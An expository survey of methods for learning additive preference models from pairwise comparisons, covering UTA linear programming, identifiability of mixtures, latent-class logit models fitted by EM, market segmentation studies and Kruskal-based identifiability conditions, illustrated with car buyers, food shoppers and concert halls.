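# Learning several additive preference models at once from pairwise comparisons

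## Additive value functions and what comparisons reveal about them

A preference model is a mathematical description of what someone wants. Analysts use such models to predict or recommend choices among options that differ in several ways, such as homes, cars or train tickets. The most common kind scores each feature of an option separately and adds the scores. Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists fit this kind of model to comparisons, which are statements that a person prefers one option to another.

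An additive model describes one person, or a group of people with the same preferences. Many collections of comparisons come from mixed populations, where some people would pay a lot for a feature that others barely value. No single model fits everyone's answers, so the analyst has to find both the groups and each group's model from the same data. Whether this can succeed depends largely on what information the data include about who gave which answer.

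### The additive model

Suppose that options differ on n criteria, a criterion being any feature on which one can rate them, such as price. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for an option with rating x₁ on the first criterion, x₂ on the second, and so on. An additive value function gives this option the score

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

and each part uᵢ is the marginal value function of criterion i. A person with this function prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y), and finds the two equally good when the scores are equal.

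Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, illustrate the model with two car buyers, a commuter who drives short distances and a traveller who drives long ones. A simpler version of their example will do here. Cars differ only in driving range and price, and a buyer's value function is

u = w × (range in units of 100 km) − (1 − w) × (price in units of €10,000),

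where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on range. Commuters have w = 1/3. An extra 100 km adds 1/3 to the score and an extra €10,000 takes away 2/3, so a commuter would pay up to €5,000 for the 100 km. Travellers have w = 2/3 and would pay up to €20,000.

Adding up separate scores works only if the criteria are independent, meaning that when two options share the same level on some criterion, replacing that shared level with another does not change which option the person prefers. This follows from the formula because the shared term appears on both sides of u(x) > u(y) and cancels. Bouyssou's *Decisions with multiple attributes* uses main courses and wine to illustrate a violation. A diner may prefer red wine to white with beef but white to red with fish, and no sum of a dish score and a wine score can reproduce both preferences.

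Independence is nearly enough for an additive value function to exist. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) review the theorems in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. With three or more criteria, a complete and consistent preference ordering has an additive value function if it satisfies independence and some technical conditions, chiefly that every criterion matters, that its scale is fine enough to offset differences on the others, and that no difference in value is infinitely large. With two criteria, the ordering must also satisfy the Thomsen condition: if (x₁, z₂) is as good as (z₁, y₂), and (z₁, x₂) is as good as (y₁, z₂), then (x₁, x₂) must be as good as (y₁, y₂). Every additive function satisfies this condition, because the terms in z cancel when the two indifferences are written as equations and added.

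Under the same conditions, the function is unique up to a change of units. If u and v are additive value functions for the same preferences, then vᵢ = αuᵢ + βᵢ for every criterion i, where the positive factor α is the same for all criteria and the constant βᵢ may differ between them. The constants don't affect any comparison. The factor must be the same for all criteria because doubling the marginal value function for range alone would double what the buyer would pay for 100 km. In the car example, requiring the two weights to add up to 1 fixes the factor, and w has meaning only relative to the units of 100 km and €10,000.

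This uniqueness is easier to see in the classical method of measuring such a function, which asks what value on one criterion would make two options equally good. These are called indifference questions. If the unit is the step from €20,000 to €25,000, a commuter could be asked what range would make a €25,000 car as good as a €20,000 car with 200 km. The answer is 300 km. When the question is repeated with 300 km in place of 200 km, the answer is 400 km. Each extra 100 km is therefore worth one price step to the commuter. For a buyer who values extra range less the more a car already has, these stretches would get longer, and their lengths would show the shape of the curve. Abdellaoui and Gonzales call the resulting series of ranges a standard sequence. Once the starting point and the unit are chosen, the person's answers determine the rest of the function.

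### Learning one function by linear programming

Indifference questions are demanding for respondents, who usually find comparisons easier to give. In *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982) introduced UTA (*utilités additives*), a method for recovering an additive value function from comparisons. UTA uses linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.

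The analyst first chooses breakpoints for each marginal value function and makes the function linear between them. Suppose ranges run from 100 to 500 km with a breakpoint at 300 km, and prices run from €50,000 down to €20,000 with a breakpoint at €35,000. The unknowns are the values at these points: u₁(100), u₁(300) and u₁(500) for range, and u₂(50), u₂(35) and u₂(20) for price in thousands of euros. Other values are interpolated, so u₁(400) is the average of u₁(300) and u₁(500). Every car's score is then linear in the unknowns, so linear programming applies. An additive value function whose marginal value functions are increasing and piecewise linear is called a UTA model.

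Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, write out the whole program. Its constraints are of three kinds:

- Monotonicity: the value never falls on the way from a worse breakpoint to a better one, so u₁(100) ≤ u₁(300) ≤ u₁(500), and likewise from €50,000 down to €20,000.
- Normalization: the worst level of each criterion has value 0, and the values of the best levels add up to 1. This uses up the free constants and the free scale factor.
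- Comparisons: for each statement that the person prefers a to b, u(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a) ≥ u(b) + σ⁺(b) − σ⁻(b) + ε. A statement that a and b are equally good gives the same line with an equals sign and no ε.

The small positive number ε keeps a strict preference from being treated as a tie. The σ terms are non-negative errors that the program can add to or subtract from an option's score to make the inequalities hold. The program minimises the sum of these errors.

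Take a commuter who compares car X, with 400 km of range at €35,000, with car Y, with 200 km at €20,000, and chooses Y. After interpolation, and leaving out the errors, the inequality for this answer is

u₂(20) ≥ ½u₁(500) + u₂(35) + ε.

The commuter's own function, rescaled to fit the normalization, has u₂(20) = 0.6, u₁(500) = 0.4 and u₂(35) = 0.3. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5 + ε, so it holds for any ε up to 0.1.

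If the smallest possible sum of errors is zero, at least one function of the chosen shape agrees with every comparison. If it is above zero, no such function exists, and Greco and colleagues list three options: add breakpoints, ask the person to reconsider some answers, or accept a function whose total error is close to the minimum.

The form of the errors has varied. Siskos (2018) recounts in *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* that the 1982 version had a single error per option, which could raise a score but not lower it, and that a 1985 revision called UTASTAR introduced the pair σ⁺ and σ⁻. Another variant attaches one error to each compared pair and weights it by the analyst's confidence in that judgment. The choice of form matters when the answers contradict each other.

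Machine-learning researchers have arrived at much the same problem. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) point out in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that with a linear value function, each comparison becomes a training example for a linear classifier, a rule that sorts points by which side of a line or plane they fall on. For example, suppose car X is 2 units better than car Y on range and 1.5 units worse on price. If someone prefers X, then 2w − 1.5(1 − w) is positive, and if they prefer Y, it is negative.

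### Why many functions fit the same answers

The value u₁(300) cancels out of the inequality for X and Y because each car's score includes half of it. The commuter's answer therefore doesn't show whether most of the value of extra range comes before or after 300 km. Nearly every finite set of comparisons leaves a similar ambiguity. Each comparison rules out the functions on one side of a boundary, but a whole region of compatible functions normally remains after all of them. Figueira, Greco and Słowiński (2007), in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, note that this region can be quite large.

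In the model with a single weight w, the region is an interval. The commuter chose Y, so 2w < 1.5(1 − w), which gives w < 3/7. If the same person would pay €4,000 for an extra 100 km, then w > 0.4(1 − w), which gives w > 2/7. Every weight between 2/7 and 3/7 fits both answers. A third answer can only narrow this interval further, and no finite number of such answers reduces it to the single value 1/3.

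Siskos gives an example in which the region is wide even though the ranking is complete. A traveller ranks five ways of making a journey, with a suburban train first, two metro routes tied for second, then the bus, then a taxi. The criteria are price, time and comfort, and the program reaches a total error of zero. For each criterion in turn, Siskos then finds the zero-error solution that gives it the most weight, where a criterion's weight is the value of its best level. One solution gives price a weight of about 0.94 and another gives price 0.05 and time 0.95, yet both reproduce the ranking exactly. UTASTAR averages the extreme solutions, which here gives price 0.51, time 0.34 and comfort 0.15, but the ranking gives no reason to prefer this average to the extremes.

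Greco and colleagues object that picking one function from the region is arbitrary, and propose keeping them all. They call a preference for a over b necessary if every compatible function scores a at least as high as b, and possible if at least one does. For the commuter with w between 2/7 and 3/7, the preference for turning down 100 km for an extra €10,000 is necessary, because accepting would require a weight above 1/2. At €6,000 the boundary is 3/8, which is inside the interval, so both answers are possible. The method shows which preferences the comparisons leave undetermined, but with few comparisons it may produce few recommendations.

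### Two groups and no common function

X has 200 km more range than Y and costs €15,000 more. A buyer prefers X exactly when 2w > 1.5(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 3/7. In a mixed population, travellers (w = 2/3) therefore choose X and commuters (w = 1/3) choose Y. Each group is consistent, but no single function, additive or not, can represent both choices, because it would have to score X above Y and Y above X.

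Linear programming does not solve this problem. If each option has its own error term, the two opposite inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 2ε, so the program has no solution. With one error term per compared pair and no required margin ε, the program has a solution, but it is misleading. The total error is smallest when X and Y have equal scores, which means w = 3/7, however many commuters and travellers took part. A buyer with that weight would pay €7,500 for 100 km, but no one in the crowd has that trade-off.

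Both groups would pay €4,000 for 100 km, and neither would pay €25,000. Their answers differ only when the price per 100 km is between €5,000 and €20,000, so a survey without questions in that range would not reveal the two groups, even with thousands of answers.

Fitting the majority's answer to each question gives the travellers' model if travellers are in the majority, and ignores the commuters. With three groups, this approach can fail outright. For example, suppose luggage space is added as a third criterion and there are three groups of equal size, each of which puts weight 2/3 on one criterion and 1/6 on each of the others. Scores are measured from the worst level of each criterion, in units of 100 km, €10,000 and 100 litres.

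| Car | Range | Price | Luggage | Score for range group | Score for price group | Score for luggage group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 km | €40,000 | 400 litres | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 400 km | €20,000 | 300 litres | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 300 km | €30,000 | 500 litres | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, which no value function can represent, even though each group has an additive one. The example depends on the third criterion, because when buyers differ only in w, the difference in score between two cars changes sign at most once as w increases. The group with the middle weight is then always in the majority, and its value function also represents the majority's preferences.

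### Three kinds of record

How an analyst can handle a mixed set of respondents depends on the information collected with their answers. In the easiest case, each respondent's group is known, perhaps because the survey asked how far people drive. The analyst can then run UTA separately on the commuters' answers and the travellers' answers.

In the second case, the answers are linked. The record shows which answers came from the same person, as a sales log with customer numbers would, but not which group that person belongs to. The analyst has to infer the groups from patterns across each person's answers. In the third case, the answers are pooled, and there is no record of which ones came from the same person, as in a sales log without customer numbers.

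Losing the links between answers can discard important information. Suppose half the answers accept a certain price for more range, and half accept a certain price for more luggage space. Half the buyers could be willing to pay for both and the other half for neither, or each buyer could be willing to pay for exactly one. A seller would want to offer these two populations different cars, and could tell them apart from linked answers but not from pooled ones, which are the same for both.

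Pooling can also hide whether there are groups at all. An even split between X and Y could come from equal numbers of travellers and commuters, or from undecided buyers who all answer at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous choice per person determines only the average preference on a question, not how much of the disagreement is lasting. Asking the same people twice shows how much is lasting. In both populations, two different buyers disagree half the time. When asked twice, travellers and commuters never change their answers, while undecided buyers change theirs half the time. If answers are coded +1 and −1, the rate of disagreement between different buyers minus the rate at which buyers change their own answers is exactly half the variance in average answers across buyers.

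### What unlimited data would settle

A model is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give the usual formal definition. Each setting of the model's parameters implies a probability distribution over the observed data, and the parameters are identifiable if two different settings never imply the same distribution. For the car buyers, the parameters are each group's weight w and its share of the buyers.

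The definition ignores some harmless ambiguity. One source is scaling, which normalization removes, and another is the labelling of groups. An analyst may call the commuters group 1 and the travellers group 2, or the reverse, and no data could distinguish the two. With r groups there are r! labellings, all of which describe the same population.

Even so, strict uniqueness is often too strong a requirement. If both groups had the same w, the answers would look the same whether the first group made up 10% of buyers or 90%, so the shares would not be identifiable. But this happens only if the two groups' w match exactly. A model is generically identifiable if uniqueness fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, which a random draw from the possible values would hit with probability zero. Allman and colleagues argue that this weaker property is generally enough for data analysis.

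Counting unknowns is not a reliable way to tell whether data determine a model's parameters. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman in which each person belongs to one of three groups and answers four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 unknowns: 12 probabilities of yes, one for each group on each question, and two free group shares. The 16 possible answer patterns have 15 free probabilities, but the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings give the same distribution.

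Whether the questions can identify w is separate from whether there are enough answers. If a dealer only ever offers X against Y, a million answers from one commuter show only that w is below 3/7, so that question does not identify w. If the dealer can vary the price difference freely, unlimited answers do identify w, and more answers will reduce any uncertainty left after fifty. Reducing it may require assumptions, however. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, consider someone who always prefers more of a good, in amounts from 0 to 1, but who compares only amounts strictly between 0 and 1. If preferences are continuous, all the answers together imply that 1 is at least as good as 0. Yet after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference still fits them all and ranks 0 above 1. Requiring that more is better, as UTA does on every criterion, removes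 the problem under fairly general conditions, and any preference that fits the answers then approaches the true one as answers accumulate. The paper's result for the value functions behind those preferences is weaker, because it guarantees convergence only for suitably chosen fitted functions.

Computational difficulty is separate from whether the data identify the value functions. With two groups and N pooled comparisons, there are 2ᴺ ways to assign comparisons to groups, and mixed-integer programming, which allows unknowns restricted to 0 or 1, has to search among them. Auriau and colleagues meet the same doubling with indifference questions. Asked what they would pay for 200 km more, a commuter answers €10,000 and a traveller €40,000, but if the answers are anonymous, each further question adds another pair to attribute. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite series of such questions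 nevertheless identifies both functions. In Siskos's journey example, by contrast, the linear program is small and easy to solve, but its solutions allow any weight on price from 0.05 to 0.94.

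## Market segmentation when each consumer answers several questions

Companies often divide customers into groups with similar preferences, which marketing researchers call segmentation, so that they can offer each group a suitable product or price. Grouping people by age or income is easy, but these characteristics may have little to do with what people want from a product. In *Market Segmentation with Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen (1995) found four groups of food shoppers with sharply different preferences but only weak demographic differences. Researchers therefore tend to group people by their preferences instead.

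The data usually come from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people evaluate whole products described on several criteria. In the choice-based version, each respondent picks one product from each of a series of sets, so each respondent's answers are linked. The models are additive, and marketing researchers call the value of each level of a criterion a part-worth.

An analyst can fit a model to each consumer and then group the consumers, or estimate the groups and their models together.

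### Fitting first and grouping afterwards

Liu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Market segmentation*, start from each consumer's comparisons of some of the products. As in UTA, they infer additive value functions from these comparisons, but they keep a set of functions for each consumer. They use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which typically draws many functions at random from those that fit the comparisons and counts how often each result occurs. They then represent each consumer by a distribution over possible rankings of the products.

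A new metric measures how similar two consumers' preferences are. Hierarchical clustering then groups the consumers. In its usual form, it starts with each consumer in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Finally, Liu and colleagues work out a representative value function for each consumer, which gives a single ranking of the products, so the company can show the consumer those at the top.

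The sets of functions preserve uncertainty about consumers' choices, as with the commuter whose weight on range lies between 2/7 and 3/7. If all weights in this interval are equally likely, there is a 37.5% chance that the commuter would pay €6,000 for an extra 100 km. A method that kept only the middle value would predict a refusal and omit this uncertainty.

However, keeping the whole set doesn't supply missing information. Suppose one commuter has said only that €7,500 per 100 km is too much, which puts w between 0 and 3/7. Another has said only that €4,000 is acceptable, which puts w between 2/7 and 1. Both have w = 1/3, but the averages of the two intervals are 0.21 and 0.64. A traveller who has answered only the €4,000 question has the same interval as the second commuter, so the clusters would reflect who answered which question.

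Asking everyone the same questions removes that distortion, but the analyst still can't see differences between consumers that the questions don't test. The analyst also loses information by fixing each consumer's set of functions before grouping the consumers, because the combined answers of similar consumers could narrow down what each of them wants.

In *A comparison of two-stage segmentation methods for choice-based conjoint data*, Crabbe, Jones and Vandebroek measured how poorly a simpler fit-then-group method can perform. They simulated 300 data sets, each with 100 or 300 consumers in one, two or three groups. Each consumer made 16 choices among three products and had a value function with six unknown part-worths. Some methods estimated these part-worths separately for each consumer and grouped the estimates, while others grouped the raw choices. The table shows how often four of the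 methods found the right number of groups.

| What the method grouped, and how | One group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual part-worths, cluster analysis | 35% | 26% | 32% |
| Individual part-worths, latent classes | 37% | 29% | 20% |
| Raw choices, cluster analysis | 88% | 68% | 35% |
| Raw choices, latent classes | 100% | 94% | 75% |

Estimation error probably explains the poor results in the first two rows. Sixteen choices are few for estimating six unknowns. When some value function fits a consumer's choices perfectly, there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because scaling up its part-worths always makes those choices more probable. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by not reducing each consumer to one estimate before clustering, so the simulation doesn't directly test their method.

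Using other people's answers can also improve individual estimates. Crabbe and colleagues cite a study by Cunningham and others that found interpretable groups from individual part-worths, using a hierarchical Bayesian method that treats consumers as draws from a common population. *Incorporating Group-Level Uncovered Structural Patterns in Estimation of Individual-Level Preferences* (Ghaderi and Kadziński, 2019) applies a related idea to value functions inferred from pairwise comparisons, estimating them jointly and using patterns found in the whole group. When two consumers rank some items similarly, the method in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses one consumer's answers to help predict comparisons that the other hasn't made.

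Raw choices performed well in the simulation partly because every consumer answered the same 16 questions. If consumers see different products, their answers can't be matched question by question. A value function for each group solves this, because it predicts answers to any question about the same criteria.

### Latent classes

A latent class is a group whose membership the analyst can't observe directly. In *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (1989), Kamakura and Russell used latent classes to divide a market into groups that differ in both brand preference and price sensitivity. They applied the model to competition between national brands and private labels. DeSarbo and colleagues adapted the model to conjoint surveys, where the products on offer may change from one question to the next.

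In this model, group s makes up a share αₛ of the population and has an additive value function vₛ. When a member of the group chooses from a set C, the probability of picking product j is

Pₛ(j | C) = exp(vₛ(j)) / Σ exp(vₛ(a)), with the sum over all products a in C.

This is the logit model. With only two products, the probability of choosing X over Y is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = vₛ(X) − vₛ(Y). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large difference makes the choice nearly certain. The scale of a value function therefore has a meaning here, unlike in UTA. Doubling every value leaves the trade-offs unchanged but makes the choices more consistent, so two latent classes can have the same trade-offs and differ only in how consistently their members answer.

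If person i chose product jᵢₙ from set Cₙ, the likelihood of all the answers is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₛ αₛ ∏ₙ Pₛ(jᵢₙ | Cₙ).

Each person stays in the same group throughout, so the product over their answers goes inside the sum over groups. This placement links the person's answers in the model. If the answers were pooled, the analyst would need a separate sum over groups for each answer.

If everyone's group were known, finding the best value functions would be an ordinary logit estimation for each group. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm replaces the unknown memberships with probabilities, which it updates as the estimates improve. Courcoux and Séménou (1997), in *Une méthode de segmentation pour l'analyse de données issues de comparaisons*, describe the steps for paired comparisons, with a score for each product in place of a value function:

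1. Choose starting values for the shares and the groups' scores at random.
2. In the E step, calculate each person's probability of belonging to each group. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the group's share times the probability that a member would give that person's answers.
3. In the M step, set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities. Then refit the group's scores to everyone's answers, weighting each person's answers by their probability of belonging to the group.
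4. Repeat the E and M steps until the likelihood barely changes.

In the car-buyer example, suppose range is in units of 100 km and price in units of €10,000. The current estimates are v = range − 2 × price for commuters and v = 2 × range − price for travellers, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These value functions are three times the ones used earlier. A consumer considers three offers, each with more range at a higher price.

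| Offer | Answer | Probability if a commuter | Probability if a traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km for €15,000 | Accepts | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 100 km for €10,000 | Accepts | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 km for €15,000 | Declines | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| All three answers | | 0.064 | 0.255 |

For example, the first offer changes a commuter's score by 2 − 3 = −1, so a commuter accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. Multiplying the bottom row by the shares gives 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.038 for commuters and 0.4 × 0.255 = 0.102 for travellers. This consumer is therefore a traveller with probability 0.102 / (0.038 + 0.102) = 0.73.

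In the M step, the consumer counts as 0.73 of a traveller and 0.27 of a commuter. If the traveller probabilities of 100 consumers add up to 46, the travellers' new share is 0.46. All three of this consumer's answers have weight 0.73 in the travellers' estimates. The refusal was unlikely for a traveller, so it pushes up the estimated importance of price for that group. Without the links between answers, we would do the same calculation for each answer separately and get traveller probabilities of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.22, so the refusal would count mainly as a commuter's answer.

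DeSarbo and colleagues fitted the model to a survey of 600 shoppers, each of whom made 16 choices among eight versions of a food product at varying prices. One version was a new diet product from a manufacturer that the paper calls Beta. The best solution had four groups of shoppers. The table adds a premium, calculated from the published coefficients, which is the extra price at which a group would find the new product and Beta's existing diet product equally good.

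| Group | Share of shoppers | Price coefficient (per dollar) | Probability of choosing the new product | Premium for the new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to Beta | 24.2% | −0.63 | 0.60 | $1.21 |
| Prefers diet products | 34.5% | −1.33 | 0.41 | $0.90 |
| Prefers regular products | 34.5% | −1.77 | 0.19 | $0.63 |
| Prefers the local brand | 6.8% | −2.83 | 0.13 | $0.71 |
| One model for everyone | 100% | −1.32 | 0.36 (observed) | $0.74 |

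The single model's premium is close to that of the smallest group, whose members rarely buy the product, and too low for the two groups most likely to buy it. The premiums look high next to an average diet price of $1.44, and DeSarbo and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in favour of new concepts, so the differences between groups are probably more reliable than the amounts themselves.

With 16 answers per person, most shoppers clearly belonged to one group. Assigning each shopper to the most probable group gave group sizes that almost matched the estimated shares.

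DeSarbo and colleagues also tried a cruder method, clustering the shoppers by how often they chose each product. The resulting groups had almost identical price coefficients, from −1.09 to −1.16, and only 57% of shoppers fell into the matching group. Choice counts don't include the prices on offer, so they can't separate shoppers who respond to price from those who switch for other reasons. However, the paper reports a slightly worse log-likelihood for this method than for the single model. Four separate maximum-likelihood fits can't jointly do worse than one common fit, so that figure must come from some other calculation, and the comparison needs some caution.

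### Two groups of concertgoers

Latent classes can also be used without criteria. Courcoux and Séménou use the Bradley–Terry model, in which option i beats option j with probability cᵢ / (cᵢ + cⱼ), where c is a positive score. This is the logit model for pairs, with c = exp(v), except that each option's score is a separate parameter instead of being computed from criteria. Another approach, also for fixed lists of options, clusters voters by each option's net wins.

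Séménou, Courcoux and colleagues (2017), in *Segmentation of subjects in multivariate paired comparisons*, extended the method to people who compare the same options in several contexts, and applied it to the acoustics of concert halls. Lokki, Pätynen and colleagues (2016), in *Concert hall acoustics*, appear to describe the same experiment. They measured six European halls with loudspeakers in place of an orchestra and recreated the sound in a laboratory. The 28 participants were professional musicians, amateur musicians and regular concertgoers.

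Each participant heard all 15 pairs of halls from three seats, with a quiet passage by Beethoven and a loud one by Bruckner. They judged every pair twice, so each person made 180 comparisons. The three seats and two passages made six contexts. Each group had a separate set of scores for each context, but each person had to belong to the same group in all six. Fitting each context separately could have put the same person in different groups for different seats, which would have been hard to interpret.

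Two groups fitted the data best, with 12 and 16 members. For Beethoven, the smaller group preferred the Vienna Musikverein, the Amsterdam Concertgebouw and the Berlin Konzerthaus at every seat. These are traditional rectangular halls, and the first two are the most reverberant of the six. The larger group disliked the Musikverein for Beethoven. For Bruckner, it clearly preferred the modern Cologne Philharmonie at seats near the orchestra.

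The participants had also compared the halls on qualities they named themselves, such as reverberance and clarity. The smaller group's preferences tended to follow reverberance, width and loudness, though for Bruckner this correlation wasn't statistically significant. The larger group's preferences tended to follow clarity. The Bradley–Terry scores alone couldn't have shown which qualities were related to each group's preferences.

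The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. Between the first and second rounds of judgments, the Cologne and Helsinki halls gained support and the Musikverein and Concertgebouw lost it. Lokki and colleagues combined the two rounds before looking for groups. Each of the 28 people gave many answers, so the evidence that their tastes differed is fairly strong, but the sample is too small and specialized to show much about how common each taste is among concertgoers.

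### How many groups, and whether the search found them

EM needs the number of groups in advance. Analysts usually fit the model with one group, then two, and so on, and compare the results. The highest achievable likelihood never falls when they add a group, since the new group could copy an existing one, so they need a rule for deciding when an improvement is worth the extra parameters.

The most common rule is the Bayesian information criterion,

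BIC = −2 ln L + K ln N,

where K is the number of free parameters and N is the sample size. The model with the lowest BIC wins. DeSarbo and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, CAIC, which adds another K. Their single model had 8 parameters and a log-likelihood of −17,391.7, while the four-group model had 35 parameters and −14,586.3. The three additional groups lowered −2 ln L by 5,611 and raised the penalty by only 275.

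The sample size is harder to define when answers are linked. The published CAIC values imply that DeSarbo and colleagues set N to the number of choices, 9,600. Crabbe and colleagues use the number of people in their BIC, which would be 600 here. Under CAIC, that change would cut the penalty per parameter from 10.2 to 7.4 and make extra groups easier to accept. The single model would still be rejected in this survey, but the change could affect a close decision between four groups and five.

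The best criterion also seems to depend on the data. In simulations, Crabbe and colleagues fitted latent classes to raw choices from three groups. AIC3, which has a penalty of 3 per parameter, found the right number of groups more often than BIC, by 11 percentage points. When they fitted latent classes to individual part-worths instead, AIC3 greatly overestimated the number of groups.

Courcoux and Séménou chose the number of groups with a simulation test, because the usual likelihood-ratio statistic doesn't have a chi-squared distribution when one group is superfluous. They generated about 100 artificial data sets from the fitted model with T groups, and checked how often adding a group improved the fit as much as it did in the real data. In the real data, 60 consumers tasted cocktails made to seven recipes from mango juice, lemon juice and blackcurrant syrup, and each consumer judged 8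 of the 21 possible pairs. The test rejected two groups in favour of three at the 3% level, but didn't support a fourth. The estimated shares of the three groups were 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19. One group liked cocktails with little lemon, another liked mango, and the largest group distinguished less between the recipes.

A more direct check is to hide some answers, fit the models to the rest and see which model predicts the hidden answers best. Chen et al. (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, use this kind of cross-validation to choose among candidate divisions of consumers into groups. Their model also allows people within a group to differ. If preferences vary continuously, a model that requires everyone in a group to be identical may need many groups, and Crabbe and colleagues warn that this can lead to a huge overestimate of their number.

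DeSarbo and colleagues' four groups fit the survey data far better than a single group did. The survey included no answers held out for testing, so the researchers couldn't check how well the groups would predict new choices.

These comparisons all assume that EM has found the best fit for each number of groups. Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but it can stop at a local optimum, where small changes no longer help even though a very different solution would fit better. The result depends heavily on the starting values. If two groups start with identical value functions, every consumer's membership probabilities equal the group shares. Both groups then receive the same update, and the algorithm never separates them.

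The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Otherwise, EM might find a poor four-group solution with a worse BIC than a good three-group one, and the analyst would choose three groups only because the search failed. If two runs reach equally high likelihoods with parameters that differ by more than the labelling of the groups, the data may not be enough to determine the parameters.

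### Why three answers can be enough

Two answers per person are too few to identify latent classes. For example, suppose each buyer in two populations answers two yes-or-no questions. In population A, half the buyers say yes to each question with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. In population B, 39% of buyers always say yes, and the other 61% say yes to each question with probability 0.18. In both populations, half the buyers say yes to any one question and 41% say yes to both. Each combination of answers is therefore as common in A as in B, so even two answers each from an unlimited number of buyers couldn't distinguish them.

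A third question of the same kind can distinguish the two populations, because 36.5% of buyers in population A say yes to all three questions, compared with 39.4% in population B.

The third answer helps because it splits the buyers into two sets that contain the groups in different proportions. The group that usually says yes makes up a larger share of the buyers who said yes, but within each group, the answers to the first two questions have the same probabilities in both sets. The analyst therefore has two tables of answers to the first two questions, each a different mixture of the same two groups' probabilities. In general, only one pair of group probabilities can produce both tables.

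Allman and colleagues build on a theorem by Kruskal that makes this precise. For each of three answers, write a matrix with one row per group, containing the group's probability of giving each possible answer. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. With r groups, all with positive shares, the shares and probabilities are identifiable if

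I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For two groups, the right side is 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so all three ranks must be 2. This means the two groups' answer probabilities must differ on each of the three questions.

If people answer more than three questions, Allman and colleagues divide the questions into three sets and treat a person's answers to each set as one combined answer. A set of three yes-or-no questions, for example, has eight possible combined answers. If the three sets have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible combined answers, the model is generically identifiable when

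min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

For yes-or-no questions, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 answers per person are enough for r groups, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Three answers are enough for two groups, five for three or four groups, and seven for five to eight groups. Goodman's example has three groups and four questions, one question short of this condition. Choices among more options contain more information, so by the same condition, three choices among eight products, as in the food survey, would be enough for up to eleven groups.

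The result has conditions that real surveys may not meet. The number of groups must be known. The three sets of answers must also be independent within each group, so once we know someone's group, knowing one set of their answers doesn't help predict another. This fails if some commuters in the same group care more about range than others, because a commuter who accepts one high price is then more likely to accept the next.

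The generic result also assumes that each group's answer probabilities can take any values, but a logit model allows only those that some value function could produce. In principle, all of these could be exceptions to the result. Allman and colleagues show that the result still holds under a similar restriction, fixing the group shares in advance, but this doesn't cover the restriction to value functions. With two groups, the analyst can verify Kruskal's condition directly by checking whether the groups' answer probabilities differ on each of three sets of questions.

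Even then, knowing the answer probabilities may not be enough to identify the value functions. If every question compares X with Y, the logit model gives the difference between the two cars' scores for each group, but not how much of it comes from range and how much from price. A second comparison with a different price per kilometre would separate the two contributions.

### Grouping and fitting by robust optimization

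Latent class models require an assumption about how people make mistakes, usually the logit formula. Optimization methods can do without it. In general, they look for a division of consumers into groups and a value function for each group that together minimize

Σᵢ Σₙ ωᵢₙ × loss(i, n) + penalty.

The loss is large when the value function of person i's group scores the option chosen in comparison n below the rejected one. The weight ωᵢₙ is the importance of that answer, and the penalty discourages complicated solutions. All of a person's answers must go to the same group, which makes the search smaller. For 600 people who each answered 16 two-way comparisons, this reduces the number of ways to form two groups from 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰, which is still too many to try.

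*Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (Amirnequiee, Naoum-Sawaya and Pun, 2025) extends an existing machine-learning method to find groups of consumers and learn their preferences simultaneously. It distinguishes feature noise from label noise. Feature noise arises when consumers compare products inaccurately, for instance because they misjudge a car's range. Label noise consists of inconsistent choices.

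Robust optimization commonly handles feature noise by requiring a solution to work even under the worst error of a given size. In the earlier example, a buyer who chose car X, with 200 km more range than Y for €15,000 more, had w above 3/7. If buyers may misjudge the range difference by up to 50 km and the price difference by up to €5,000, then in the worst case X appears to offer only 150 km more range for €20,000 more. For the choice of X to make sense even then, w must be above 4/7. By the same reasoning, a buyer who chooses Y must have w below 2/7.

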